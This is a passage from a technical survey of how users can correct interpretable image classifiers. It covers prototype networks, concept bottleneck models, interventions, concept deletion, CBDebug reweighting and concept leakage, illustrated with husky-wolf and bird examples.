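| Penalise the weights and retrain the final sum | 8.4 min | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Participants removed 81 prototypes on average. The task took 33.6 minutes with Proto-RSet, most of it spent looking through pictures, whereas ProtoPDebug needed over an hour and a half of computing for a single retraining and gave much less predictable results. Proto-RSet did not make the network more accurate, perhaps because the squares were only in the training photographs. On a photograph without a square, a prototype for squares has little to match, so removing it changes little. The study shows that people without training can make a network drop prototypes quickly and with little computing, but it is weaker evidence that doing so improves the predictions.

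Proto-RSet's refusal to remove a prototype is useful, but it doesn't show that the prototype is valid. Donnelly and colleagues removed nine of the 21 prototypes in a skin-lesion classifier because these duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program reported that it could not remove a tenth, which also seemed confounded. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They present the refusal as protection against an unreasonable request that conflicts with the data. But Proto-RSet would also refuse to remove a strong confounder, because it limits training loss and the confounder keeps that loss low. In the husky example, every network that performs well on the training data might need the snow. The user would then be right to insist on removing it, but she would need new data or new prototypes. Proto-RSet can draw extra prototypes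 from random patches of the training images, but they help only if the existing embeddings capture the valid features.

### Which property of the patch counts?

The participants on Prolific only had to tell a bird from its background or spot a coloured square. A prototype showing a blue wing is harder to judge, because the user can't tell from the picture whether the network matches the colour, the shape or the pattern of the feathers. Rejecting the prototype has the same drawback as marking the red sports car, and a user who approves it may accept a property she would have objected to.

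The network may also match something that people cannot see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches with high similarity scores also look alike to people, and whether patches that look alike get high scores. They made changes to the images that were too small for a person to notice, and did not ask people to rate the patches.

The first experiment used photographs in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head of another bird. The researchers then altered the pixels by at most 8 steps out of 255, choosing changes that would move the match elsewhere. In one example, the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than its earlier match to the head. The photographs looked the same, and the network still classified them correctly. An ordinary user would rarely encounter noise designed for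 this purpose, but the experiment shows that the scores can depend only loosely on what is visible.

The second experiment is closer to everyday conditions. The researchers applied heavy JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained new networks. The prototypes matched sensible parts of compressed test photographs. On the uncompressed versions, which look almost identical, the scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell too. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, much as a network trained on a hospital's images might use traces of the hospital's scanner.

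A user would have no reason to object, because the picture shows a bird's head matched to a bird's head. With ProtoPDebug, she might even approve the prototype, and the remembering loss would then strengthen it even though it depends on compression. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

For properties that people can see, one remedy is to show more pictures. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) modifies prototype networks so that several training patches represent each prototype. If the patches show a wing, a tail and a throat in the same shade of blue, the user can infer that the colour matters. Another remedy is to measure the properties separately. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020) adds a measure of how much a prototype depends on visual attributes such as colour, and a later design, LucidPPN,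 separates out the effect of colour. Interactive concept swapping networks go further by learning prototypes for individual properties instead of patches.

These methods mainly help the user understand a prototype. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, which also lets her split a prototype that mixes two things, such as a bird's head and its wings. YoursProtoP duplicates the prototype, and the user sorts some of the matching patches into two groups. Training then fits one copy to each group while the rest of the network stays fixed. A program picks out the prototypes whose patches fall into clearly separate clusters, so she doesn't have to search through hundreds.

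Michalski and colleagues tested splitting inconsistent prototypes on computer-generated birds with known parts and on photographs of birds, cars and pets. For the photographs, people used a website to confirm that a prototype was inconsistent, sort its patches and judge the result. The researchers report that splitting made the prototypes more consistent without reducing accuracy.

But the two groups cannot share a patch. A user can separate heads from wings, which appear in different patches, but not "blue" from "wing" if every patch shows a blue wing. In that case it is also hardest to see whether the network relies on the color or the part. She can make the split if some patches show blue tails and others brown wings, but that variety in the data would also have helped the network learn the difference without her.

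*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* describes a model that predicts named concepts, as a CBM does, but also has prototypes for each concept that show which image parts the model uses as evidence for it. If the prototypes for "wing" show branches, a user can tell from the name that they are wrong and correct them directly.

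## How does a user correct a named concept, and does the correction last?

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a concept predictor takes a picture and predicts a value for each named concept on a list. The second part of the model predicts the label from those values alone. "Blue" and "wing" can be separate concepts, so a user who objects to one can change it without changing the other. A prototype of a blue wing doesn't allow this because it combines the two.

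Researchers had built such models before, but ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) closed most of the gap by taking an existing network, resizing one layer so that it had one number per concept, and training those numbers to match concept labels. Someone has to label the training data with concepts as well as categories, but a person can then replace a predicted concept value with the right one and see how the predicted category changes. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention.

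### One value corrected

Suppose a CBM tells huskies from wolves using three concepts. Its second part is a linear layer, which adds up the weighted concept values and subtracts 1 to get a score. A positive score means "husky" and a negative score means "wolf". The input picture shows a husky on grass with its tail half hidden behind a fence.

| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | After the correction |
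| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curled tail | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Blue eyes | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Snow | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | −0.3 | 2.4 |

The logistic function turns −0.3 into a 43% probability of "husky", so the model's label is "wolf". The user checks the values, sees that the tail is in fact curled, and sets that value to 1. The probability rises to 92% and the label changes to "husky" without retraining.

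Koh and colleagues tested interventions with a program that looked up the true value of a concept. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-point scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Correcting two of the ten cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The other was to name the species in the CUB photographs from 112 yes-or-no attributes, which the program corrected in groups, for instance all the wing colours at once. Accuracy rose here too, but only after the program had corrected several groups, partly because it picked them at random.

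How much an intervention helps depends on how the developer trained the two parts:

- **Independent** training fits the second part to the true concept values.
- **Sequential** training fits the second part to the values that the finished concept predictor produces.
- **Joint** training fits both parts together, minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts.

Before any intervention, the joint model named 80.1% of the birds correctly and the independent model 76.0%. Interventions helped the independent model more because its second part was trained on true concept values, which interventions supply. In a joint model for X-rays with λ at only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the model's second part had learned to use numbers that no longer matched the concepts' names. A developer who chooses a model by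 accuracy alone may therefore pick one that responds badly to correction.

### Which concept to ask about

Nobody will check 112 attributes for every bird, so it matters which ones the user sees first. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the system choose its questions separately for each picture. Their method, CooP, gives every concept that the user has not yet checked a score and asks about the highest:

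score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept, which is highest when the model gives the concept a probability of 0.5. Influence is how much the answer would change the probability of the current label, averaged over the possible answers. The developer sets the cost. For chest X-rays, the researchers set it to 1, 3 or 10 depending on how hard a concept is to judge. They tuned the constants α, β and γ on held-out data.

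For the husky on grass, the prediction about the eyes is more uncertain than the one about the tail (0.72 bits of entropy against 0.47), but the tail has five times the influence (0.015 against 0.003). If uncertainty dominates the score, CooP selects the eyes for the user to check, and the label stays "wolf" even after the user says they are brown. If influence dominates, CooP selects the tail, and the user's answer changes the label.

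Chauhan and colleagues report gains of 5 to 10% over competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays, with five answers per picture. Elsewhere they report a gain of 20 to 25% over any fixed order of questions. They don't reconcile the two figures, so the lower range is safer. On the knee X-rays, an older method that learns what to ask by trial and error did slightly better after the first few questions.

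All the answers came from the dataset, including some that a person couldn't have got from the photograph. For one bird, CooP's queries covered the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were folded. Such queries make sense for a model that can already recognise the visible features. The dataset could answer them because it gives every bird of a species the same attributes, so the simulated user was in effect looking them up by species. Koh and colleagues had avoided this problem by correcting only attributes visible in the photograph.

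An intervention also needs a rule for setting the new value. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this rule the strategy and distinguishes it from the policy, which picks the concept. The second part of some CBMs reads raw scores instead of probabilities, and "yes" has no obvious raw score, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a correction to one concept also updates the others, which can reduce the number of questions the user has to answer. After corrections on the bird photographs, this model predicted concepts more accurately than CEM, a CBM variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers.

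### When corrections help and when they hurt

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested corrections on a model that compares pictures with text. The model gives both the picture and each category's name a value for every concept, then picks the category whose values best match the picture's. The researchers raised the values of the concepts labelled as present in each test picture. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the birds. The corrections also made 2.7% of the right answers wrong on ImageNet and 9.9% on the birds. The gains depended on correcting the right concepts. When the researchers shuffled the concept labels, so that the corrections went to the wrong concepts, accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on the birds.

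These results may still be too optimistic. A program had labelled the concepts, and in the training data it searched each picture only for concepts associated with the picture's true category. If it labelled the test pictures in the same way, every correction revealed something about the true category. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the second part of a CBM with a large language model, so corrections can be in ordinary language. On data without concept labels, it overtook competing models within five corrections. This result has a similar weakness, because the corrections came from another language model that had been told the right category.

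Evidence about interventions also comes from very few datasets. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found that 72 of 123 papers on concept models had used the CUB bird dataset, whose concept labels are noisy and incomplete. They built a benchmark from artificial data, in which the true concepts and the rule linking them to the label are known exactly. One task is to sort cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents, by body parts such as feet and knees. The table gives a standard CBM's accuracy before and after correcting every uncertain concept. The simulated expert and the language model were each right about 80% of the time on the first two lists.

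| Concept list | No corrections | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts used in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Parts that annotators would list | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same parts, labelled by a program | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |

An ordinary network without a bottleneck got 88% right. The CBM did clearly better only with the ideal list and perfect corrections. With the annotators' list, it stayed about two percentage points behind even after perfect corrections, because some test robots had foot shapes that the list did not cover.

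On the two automated lists, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the model less accurate. The researchers traced this to concept leakage, in which a predicted value carries information beyond the named concept. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they rounded each predicted value to yes or no, which left the model's answers about the concepts unchanged. This is a serious problem for anyone who has a program supply the concepts to save on labelling, because a user's corrections then reduce accuracy even when they are right.

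When the person makes mistakes, allowing more corrections can reduce the gain in accuracy. With the ideal list, the simulated expert raised accuracy to 88.6% with at most one correction per robot, but only to 86.0% with no limit, presumably because later answers more often replaced a correct value with a wrong one. The gain also depends on which concepts the person gets wrong. The expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model only 11%, even though they were about equally accurate overall. The language model was no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the gains swapped too.

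In the benchmark's other task, the model checks completed Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. The model passes boards it is unsure about to a person and must classify 99% of the rest correctly. On clear images, an ordinary network could decide only 3% of the boards, while the CBM decided 80%. Skirzyński and colleagues define the work saved as the share of boards decided minus the average share of concepts a person has to check. Checking up to three concepts on each doubtful board raised the work saved from 79.8% to 81.9%, and checking all 27 lowered it to 74.5%, though the margins of error are wide.

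Small errors also add up over a long list of conditions. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept. At 3%, the share is 56%. Checking whether a tax form is complete has the same structure, so the researchers expect the results to carry over to it.

### The next husky

An intervention changes one concept value for one picture. It doesn't change the concept predictor, which will probably misread the next half-hidden tail in the same way. It also leaves the weights unchanged, which is the greater problem for a confounder.

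For a husky in snow with a curled tail and brown eyes, the example model predicts all three concepts perfectly (1, 0 and 1), but the score is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, which means "wolf". The user has no concept value to correct. She could get the right label by falsely claiming that there is no snow in the picture, but she would be compensating for a bad weight and would have to repeat the claim for every husky in snow. Interventions therefore suit a model that misreads concepts, but not one that reads them correctly and relies on the wrong ones.

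A concept bottleneck gives some protection against confounders even before a user corrects anything. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, such as forest paths, and switched the backgrounds in the test photographs. An ordinary network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, and the CBMs about 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the training photographs showed it against many backgrounds, and the concept predictor was less likely to associate it with any one of them. But an error rate of 48% is twice the independent model's rate on normal photographs, and this protection would not help if the concept list included "forest".

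### Remembering earlier corrections

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) presents CB2M, a method that makes interventions last by storing them in two linked memories added to a CBM. For each picture that a user corrects, one memory stores the picture's encoding, the list of numbers that feeds the last layer of the concept predictor, and the other stores the corrected concept values. For each new picture, the program finds the nearest stored encoding and applies the linked correction only if the distance is below a threshold.

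The threshold controls how widely a correction applies. If it is too low, the "curled tail" correction helps only with near copies of the first photograph, and if it is too high, the program also labels wolves standing behind fences as having curled tails. The researchers choose the largest threshold at which the stored corrections do not lower accuracy on the training data.

The researchers tested the method with simulated corrections on images of birds and handwritten digits. In the digit tasks, the concepts are the digits from 0 to 9 and the label is "odd" or "even". One version had very few nines in the training data, and in another the digits' colours were a confounder. The last column of the table gives the results for a CBM that they trained further on the same corrected examples.

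| Test data | CBM | CBM with memory | CBM trained further |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits with few nines | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Coloured digits | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on the bird photographs that the memory selected, but the overall gain of 4.3 points implies that it selected only about one in twenty. The bird test was also easy in one respect, because the test images were blurred, noisy or recoloured versions of photographs that the program had corrected.

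Further training did better than storing corrections in a memory on two of the three datasets, by a wide margin on the coloured digits. Steinmann and colleagues reply that repeating the training takes a lot of computation for a large model, while adding to a memory takes almost none. Their better argument is that a user can open the memory, find a correction that turned out to be wrong and delete it. This is hard to do once training has mixed the correction into the network's weights.

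The mistake memory is also useful before a user makes any corrections, because the model is probably wrong about a picture that resembles its known mistakes. On data without confounders, checking for this resemblance found mistakes about as well as looking for low-confidence predictions. On the coloured digits, it ranked a mistake above a correct prediction 83% of the time, compared with 66% for low confidence. A model that relies on a confounder is often confident when it is wrong, so its confidence is a poor guide to which pictures a user should check.

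CB2M repairs only misread concepts. It could be applied to the coloured digits because the colours had led the concept predictor to the wrong digit. For the husky in snow, the predictor reads every concept correctly, so the only correction CB2M could store is the false claim that there is no snow.

### Deleting a concept

The fault in that case is the weight of −3 on "snow", which a user can correct by setting it to zero. The husky in snow then scores 3 − 1 = 2 and is classified as a husky. A wolf in snow, with a straight tail and yellow eyes, scores −1 and is still classified as a wolf. The change applies to every future picture. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) call this a global edit and consider it more useful than an intervention when a model has learned a false association. In their trial with users, such edits improved models without retraining.

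Post-hoc CBM makes concept bottleneck models (CBMs) easier to apply because it turns an already trained network into one. For each concept, an SVM finds a direction in the network's activations from about 50 pictures that show the concept and 50 that do not. A vision-language model can also supply the direction from the concept's name. A new picture's position along each direction becomes its value for that concept, and only the linear layer that turns these values into a prediction needs training. With eight medical concepts, such a model was nearly as good at recognising malignant skin lesions as the original network (AUROC 0.947 versus 0.963).

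Accuracy drops when the list of concepts is too short for the task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues restore it by adding a second path that predicts the label directly from the network's internal numbers. If a user deletes "snow" from the list, this second path doesn't change and may still detect snow.

Long lists of concepts are also hard for a user to check. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, cite a Post-hoc CBM with about 500 non-zero weights for ten categories, or about 50 concepts to inspect per category. They also note that correlated concepts in a linear layer compensate for each other, so irrelevant ones can end up with large weights. Their model replaces the linear layer with a curve for each of a few selected concepts, which leaves much less to check.

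Deleting a concept can also remove something a user would have wanted to correct. In the robot benchmark, the model could not detect knees, so Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight on "has knees" to zero. This improved accuracy before any corrections. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points instead of about eight, which left the constrained model less accurate than the unconstrained one. A concept that a model detects poorly may still be a valid reason for the label, and a developer who measures accuracy only without corrections would not notice the loss.

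The most serious failure occurs when the model depends on the confounder for nearly everything. Suppose every wolf in the training data stood in snow, and the model learned weights of 0.5 for the tail, 0 for the eyes and −4 for snow, with 2 added to the total. After the user deletes "snow", every picture scores at least 2, and the model calls every wolf a husky. Something like this probably happened when Enouen and Galhotra asked people to correct a waterbird classifier, a Post-hoc CBM, which did worse after deletion. When a language model chose the concepts to delete, the classifier's worst-group accuracy fell to 2.5%. PIP-Net, a prototype network tested on the same birds, improved slightly after deletion, from 71.9% to 74.4%. It had 100 to 200 concepts, compared with the Post-hoc CBM's 10 to 30, so more concepts remained after deletion.

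Retraining after deleting a concept lets the model learn new weights for the remaining concepts. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids full retraining by estimating what the parameters would have been without the concept and updating them to match. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also tests the removal of faulty concept labels. In a test with 10% of the concept labels in the bird data flipped, removing the faulty labels with this method gave an F1 score within 0.003 of full retraining.

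However, imitating a retrained model is useful only if retraining would solve the problem, and with confounded data it often does not. The retrained waterbird model switched to other backgrounds, and the same happened with photographs of cats and dogs, where the confounder was whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors. The original model associated "bookcase" with cats, and after that concept was deleted and the model was retrained, it used "bedroom" instead. This happened because any concept that revealed the setting still helped predict the label in the training pictures.

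### From a rejected concept to a weight for every picture

CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's method, therefore changes which concepts help the model fit the training pictures. It starts from the list of concepts the user has rejected and works in three steps, which they call label, reweight and augment.

To label the training pictures, the original model scores each one on every concept the user rejected. If the user rejects "beach", "lake" and "forest", each of the 4,795 bird pictures gets three scores. The user judges three words without anyone having to mark pictures.

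The reweighting step passes these scores and the labels to the shuffling procedure, which gives each picture the weight u = η / (1 − η), where η is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the picture came from the shuffled data. This ratio estimates how common the picture's combination of label and background would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it is in the training data. Waterbirds on land are rare in the training data but much more common in the shuffled data, so they get large weights. To make the weights more stable, the program averages them over five shuffles and only scores pictures that the classifier was not trained on.

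The first three columns of the table below show the bird data and the average weights for one user's feedback. The last column gives the weights, calculated from the picture counts, that would make background and label exactly independent.

| Group | Pictures | CBDebug's weight | Weight for full independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
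| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

CBDebug's weights remove only about half of the association between bird type and background. They raise the share of waterbirds on land from 5% to about 39%, while about 88% of landbirds are still on land. The background therefore still predicts the label, though much less reliably. Some shortfall is to be expected, because the program has to infer the background from concept scores and a user may not have rejected every background concept.

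**Augment.** With 56 pictures carrying so much weight, training can become unstable. CBDebug therefore also alters pictures that fit the unwanted pattern. It alters each picture with probability

p = ((u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min))^γ

where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights and γ is usually 2. If every picture had its group's average weight, the program would alter all the waterbirds on water, 85% of the landbirds on land, 42% of the landbirds on water and none of the waterbirds on land. For a Post-hoc CBM, it blends three parts of the original picture with one part of a picture showing a rejected concept. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show one. The label stays the same, so the model sees waterbirds with bits of forest over them. The program picks the rejected concept at random, however, and will sometimes add a lake to a bird that was already on one.

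CBDebug then retrains the model on the weighted and altered pictures. It retrains only the linear layer of a Post-hoc CBM, but the whole network of a PIP-Net, including the part that recognises concepts.

### What the retraining achieved

The table shows worst-group accuracy after people rejected concepts. MetaShift is the set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. ProtoPDebug has to retrain the part of the model that recognises concepts, so it does not work with a Post-hoc CBM.

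| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug was the best of these methods in all four cases. The largest gain, 26 points, was on the model that started out worst, but it only brought that model to 51.9%, hardly better than guessing between two kinds of bird. The other gains were between 5 and 8 points. Average accuracy also rose in every case, so any losses in other groups did not cancel out the gain in the worst group.

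ProtoPDebug brought no improvement here, although it had clearly improved a bird classifier over several rounds of feedback in its developers' own tests. Enouen and Galhotra gave it one round, on a different kind of prototype network. Its penalty keeps the network from using the rejected patches, but the network still trains on the same pictures, in which 95% of waterbirds are on water, so other patches of background are just as useful. CBDebug has the advantage of making all such patches less useful at once, including ones the user never saw.

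The researchers also tried two methods that use no human feedback. One of them, Learning from Failure, trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the examples that model gets wrong. With PIP-Net, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.4% on the birds and 56.0% on MetaShift. Its gain was nearly half of CBDebug's on the birds and about three quarters on MetaShift. The user's judgement therefore adds something, but less than comparing CBDebug with the original model suggests. Its main value may be control, since a user can keep a background concept that she knows will remain reliable, while an automatic method has no access to that knowledge.

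Enouen and Galhotra then replaced the people with GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old language model. They told it the task and asked whether each concept was spurious, meaning that it was not a physical attribute of the object and might occur with the label only by coincidence. This let them test two more datasets with Post-hoc CBMs. On CelebA, where the model has to tell blond hair from dark in portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, AUROC rose from 39.3%, worse than chance, to 58.0%. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.5% to 87.5%, a little less than with people's feedback.

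The portraits also show that the correction can be incomplete. The original model's main concepts for dark hair included "male face" and "building". After CBDebug, the most important concept was "dark color", as a user would hope, but the next two were "granite" and "mirror", and "house" was also in the top five. None of those last three is evidence of dark hair. The language model had judged a list that mixed hair and face concepts with hundreds of general ones, and either it did not reject these three or the retrained model began using them in a new way.

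Weighting without altered pictures did better than the full method on the worst group in the portraits (53.3%), as it had on the birds, but it did worse on MetaShift and the lesions. Because the results vary so much, it is unclear which version is better.

CBDebug allows only one verdict per concept for the whole task because of how it weights training examples. The CBM itself doesn't impose this limit, since its linear layer has a separate weight for every pair of concept and category. A user who only deletes weights could therefore remove "snow" as a reason for "wolf" and keep it for "ski slope". CBDebug's example weights weaken the connection between snow and every label, so a picture of a snow-covered ski slope would count for less in training because it shows what a ski slope usually looks like.

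## Do the user and the model mean the same thing by a concept's name?

A user who gives CBDebug the word "beach" or corrects "curled tail" assumes that the model's value for that concept depends only on whether the concept appears in the picture. But training only pushes each value toward "yes" or "no" on labelled pictures, and a number between 0 and 1 can hold much more information than a yes or no. In the robot benchmark, true corrections lowered accuracy because of this extra information.

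### Two birds with blue wings

Suppose a CBM has to tell indigo buntings from blue jays using only one concept, "blue wings". Both species have blue wings, so the true value is 1 for every photograph. The concept predictor gives buntings 0.95 and jays 0.75, perhaps because a jay's wings also have black bars and white patches. The second part of the model multiplies the predicted value by 20 and subtracts 17, and a positive score means "bunting".

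| Photograph | Predicted value | Score | Label | Score after setting the value to 1 | New label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bunting | 0.95 | 2 | Bunting | 3 | Bunting |
| Jay | 0.75 | −2 | Jay | 3 | Bunting |

Without any corrections, the model classifies every bird correctly. A user sees that the jay's wings are plainly blue and raises the value for blue wings from 0.75 to 1. Her correction is true, but it raises the probability of "bunting" from 12% to 95%, so the model misclassifies the jay.

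This is concept leakage. The value for "blue wings" also encodes the species, and the second part has learned to use that information. The usual check on a concept predictor would not reveal the problem, because 0.95 and 0.75 both round to "yes" and the predictor scores 100%.

### How researchers found the leak

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained CBMs to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from a single concept and compared each one with a model given the true value of that concept. The jointly trained CBMs had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50 of a grade, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the models given true values. The joint models could not have done so much better if their concept values had recorded only the named concept, so those values must have carried other information about the grade. Giving the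 joint models all ten concepts reduced the error only to 0.42.

Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to make a CBM work as intended. Sequential training, in which the concept predictor never sees the labels, came much closer to the true values than joint training did, but its predicted values still did slightly better than the true ones for nine of the ten concepts.

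Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that a sequentially trained CBM's concept predictions can leak a lot of information beyond the concepts themselves. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a CBM to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining picture, so the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

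A network's probability for "four" depends on how far a picture lies from its boundary around fours. Two pictures that the network confidently rejects as fours can still get different probabilities, and those differences follow the way the digits vary in general. The probability for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures varied most, and that position alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

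A missing concept makes the leak worse. In another of their tests, the label was positive if at least two of three unrelated concepts held, and the researchers left one concept off the list. The true values of the other two determine the label only when they agree, so predictions based on those values alone can reach an AUROC of at most 0.875. But a joint CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Adding an unnamed slot for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the model did not consistently put the missing information there.

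Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also blamed short concept lists, along with concept predictors that are not expressive enough. As a result, they wrote, training the second part of the model on predicted probabilities improves the labels but corrupts the concept predictions and makes interventions less useful.

### Measuring leakage and rounding it away

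More recent work measures leakage in terms of information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this score for each concept:

leakage into the label = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is its predicted value and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I(ĉ; y) is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing ĉ. With equal numbers of buntings and jays, H(y) is one bit, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Knowing the predicted value for "blue wings" removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing the true value removes none, so the score is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum.

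A similar score measures leakage between concepts. Jays have crests and buntings do not, so the model's value for "blue wings" also indicates whether the bird has a crest, even though the true wing colour does not. A user who changes the wing value therefore also changes the model's information about the crest.

The obvious remedy is to round every predicted value to 0 or 1 before the second part uses it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. The model was highly accurate with unrounded values, but rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. Rounding would also stop the leak in the bird example, but both species would then have the value 1, and the model could only guess between them. Mahinpei and colleagues add that rounding does not fully solve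 the problem, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together encode a lot about a picture.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept as a list of numbers to gain accuracy, but according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), these lists also tend to increase leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports less leakage in models whose structure limits which concepts can influence each other and the label.

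### What does the detector respond to?

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for individual concepts in the CUB bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they used. Both independent and joint training gave these results. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps. For example, brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill had nearly the same map. A user who saw only the map for the breast might conclude that the model was using the right part of the image.

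The concept labels may be partly to blame. Because CUB assigns attributes by species, a network can predict "blue wings" by recognising the species from its head, and the prediction counts as correct even when the wings are hidden. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues against dismissing concept bottleneck models on this evidence without testing them on data in which annotators marked a concept as present only when it was visible.

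The saliency maps are also doubtful evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept predictors, and a saliency map can mislead about any network. A more convincing test would be to recolour the wing and see whether the concept's value changes, then change the rest of the bird and see whether the value stays the same.

### Concepts labelled by a program

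Many recent CBMs get their concept labels from a vision-language model, which makes it harder to know what a name refers to. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared three such models with human annotation on the CUB bird dataset, photographs of celebrities' faces and computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The table gives precision (how often the model was right when it marked a concept as present) and recall (how much of what people had marked the model also found), averaged over the concepts.

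| Labelling model | Birds | Faces | Shapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 53% / 58% | 58% / 65% | 32% / 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 97% / 90% | 56% / 54% | 18% / 64% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 92% / 66% | 69% / 67% | 13% / 13% |

The models did worst on the shapes, even though these are the easiest for a person. The researchers suspect that the artificial pictures were too different from the photographs the models were trained on. All three models are small by current standards, and a larger one would probably agree with people more often but cost more to run.

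The models could predict labels well even when they predicted concepts poorly. On the faces, where the task was to predict the celebrity's sex, the CBMs trained on program-made labels reached F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a CBM trained on human annotation. Their AUROC for the concepts was only 0.32 to 0.51, compared with 0.75, and a score below 0.5, taken at face value, is worse than guessing. A user who compared only the F1 scores would have ranked the model with the best concepts joint last.

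Debole and colleagues measured leakage by ranking the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then checking whether the predicted values of the least relevant ones helped a simple classifier predict the label better than the true values did. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more leakage, the human-labelled CBM scored 0.41 on the faces and the others scored from 0.42 to 0.99, so human labels did not prevent leakage either. On the birds, the program-labelled models scored 0.02 or less and the human-labelled one 0.10. But a low score can also mean that the predicted values carry little information. On the shapes, for example, one model scored only 0.06 and was almost useless at predicting the label.

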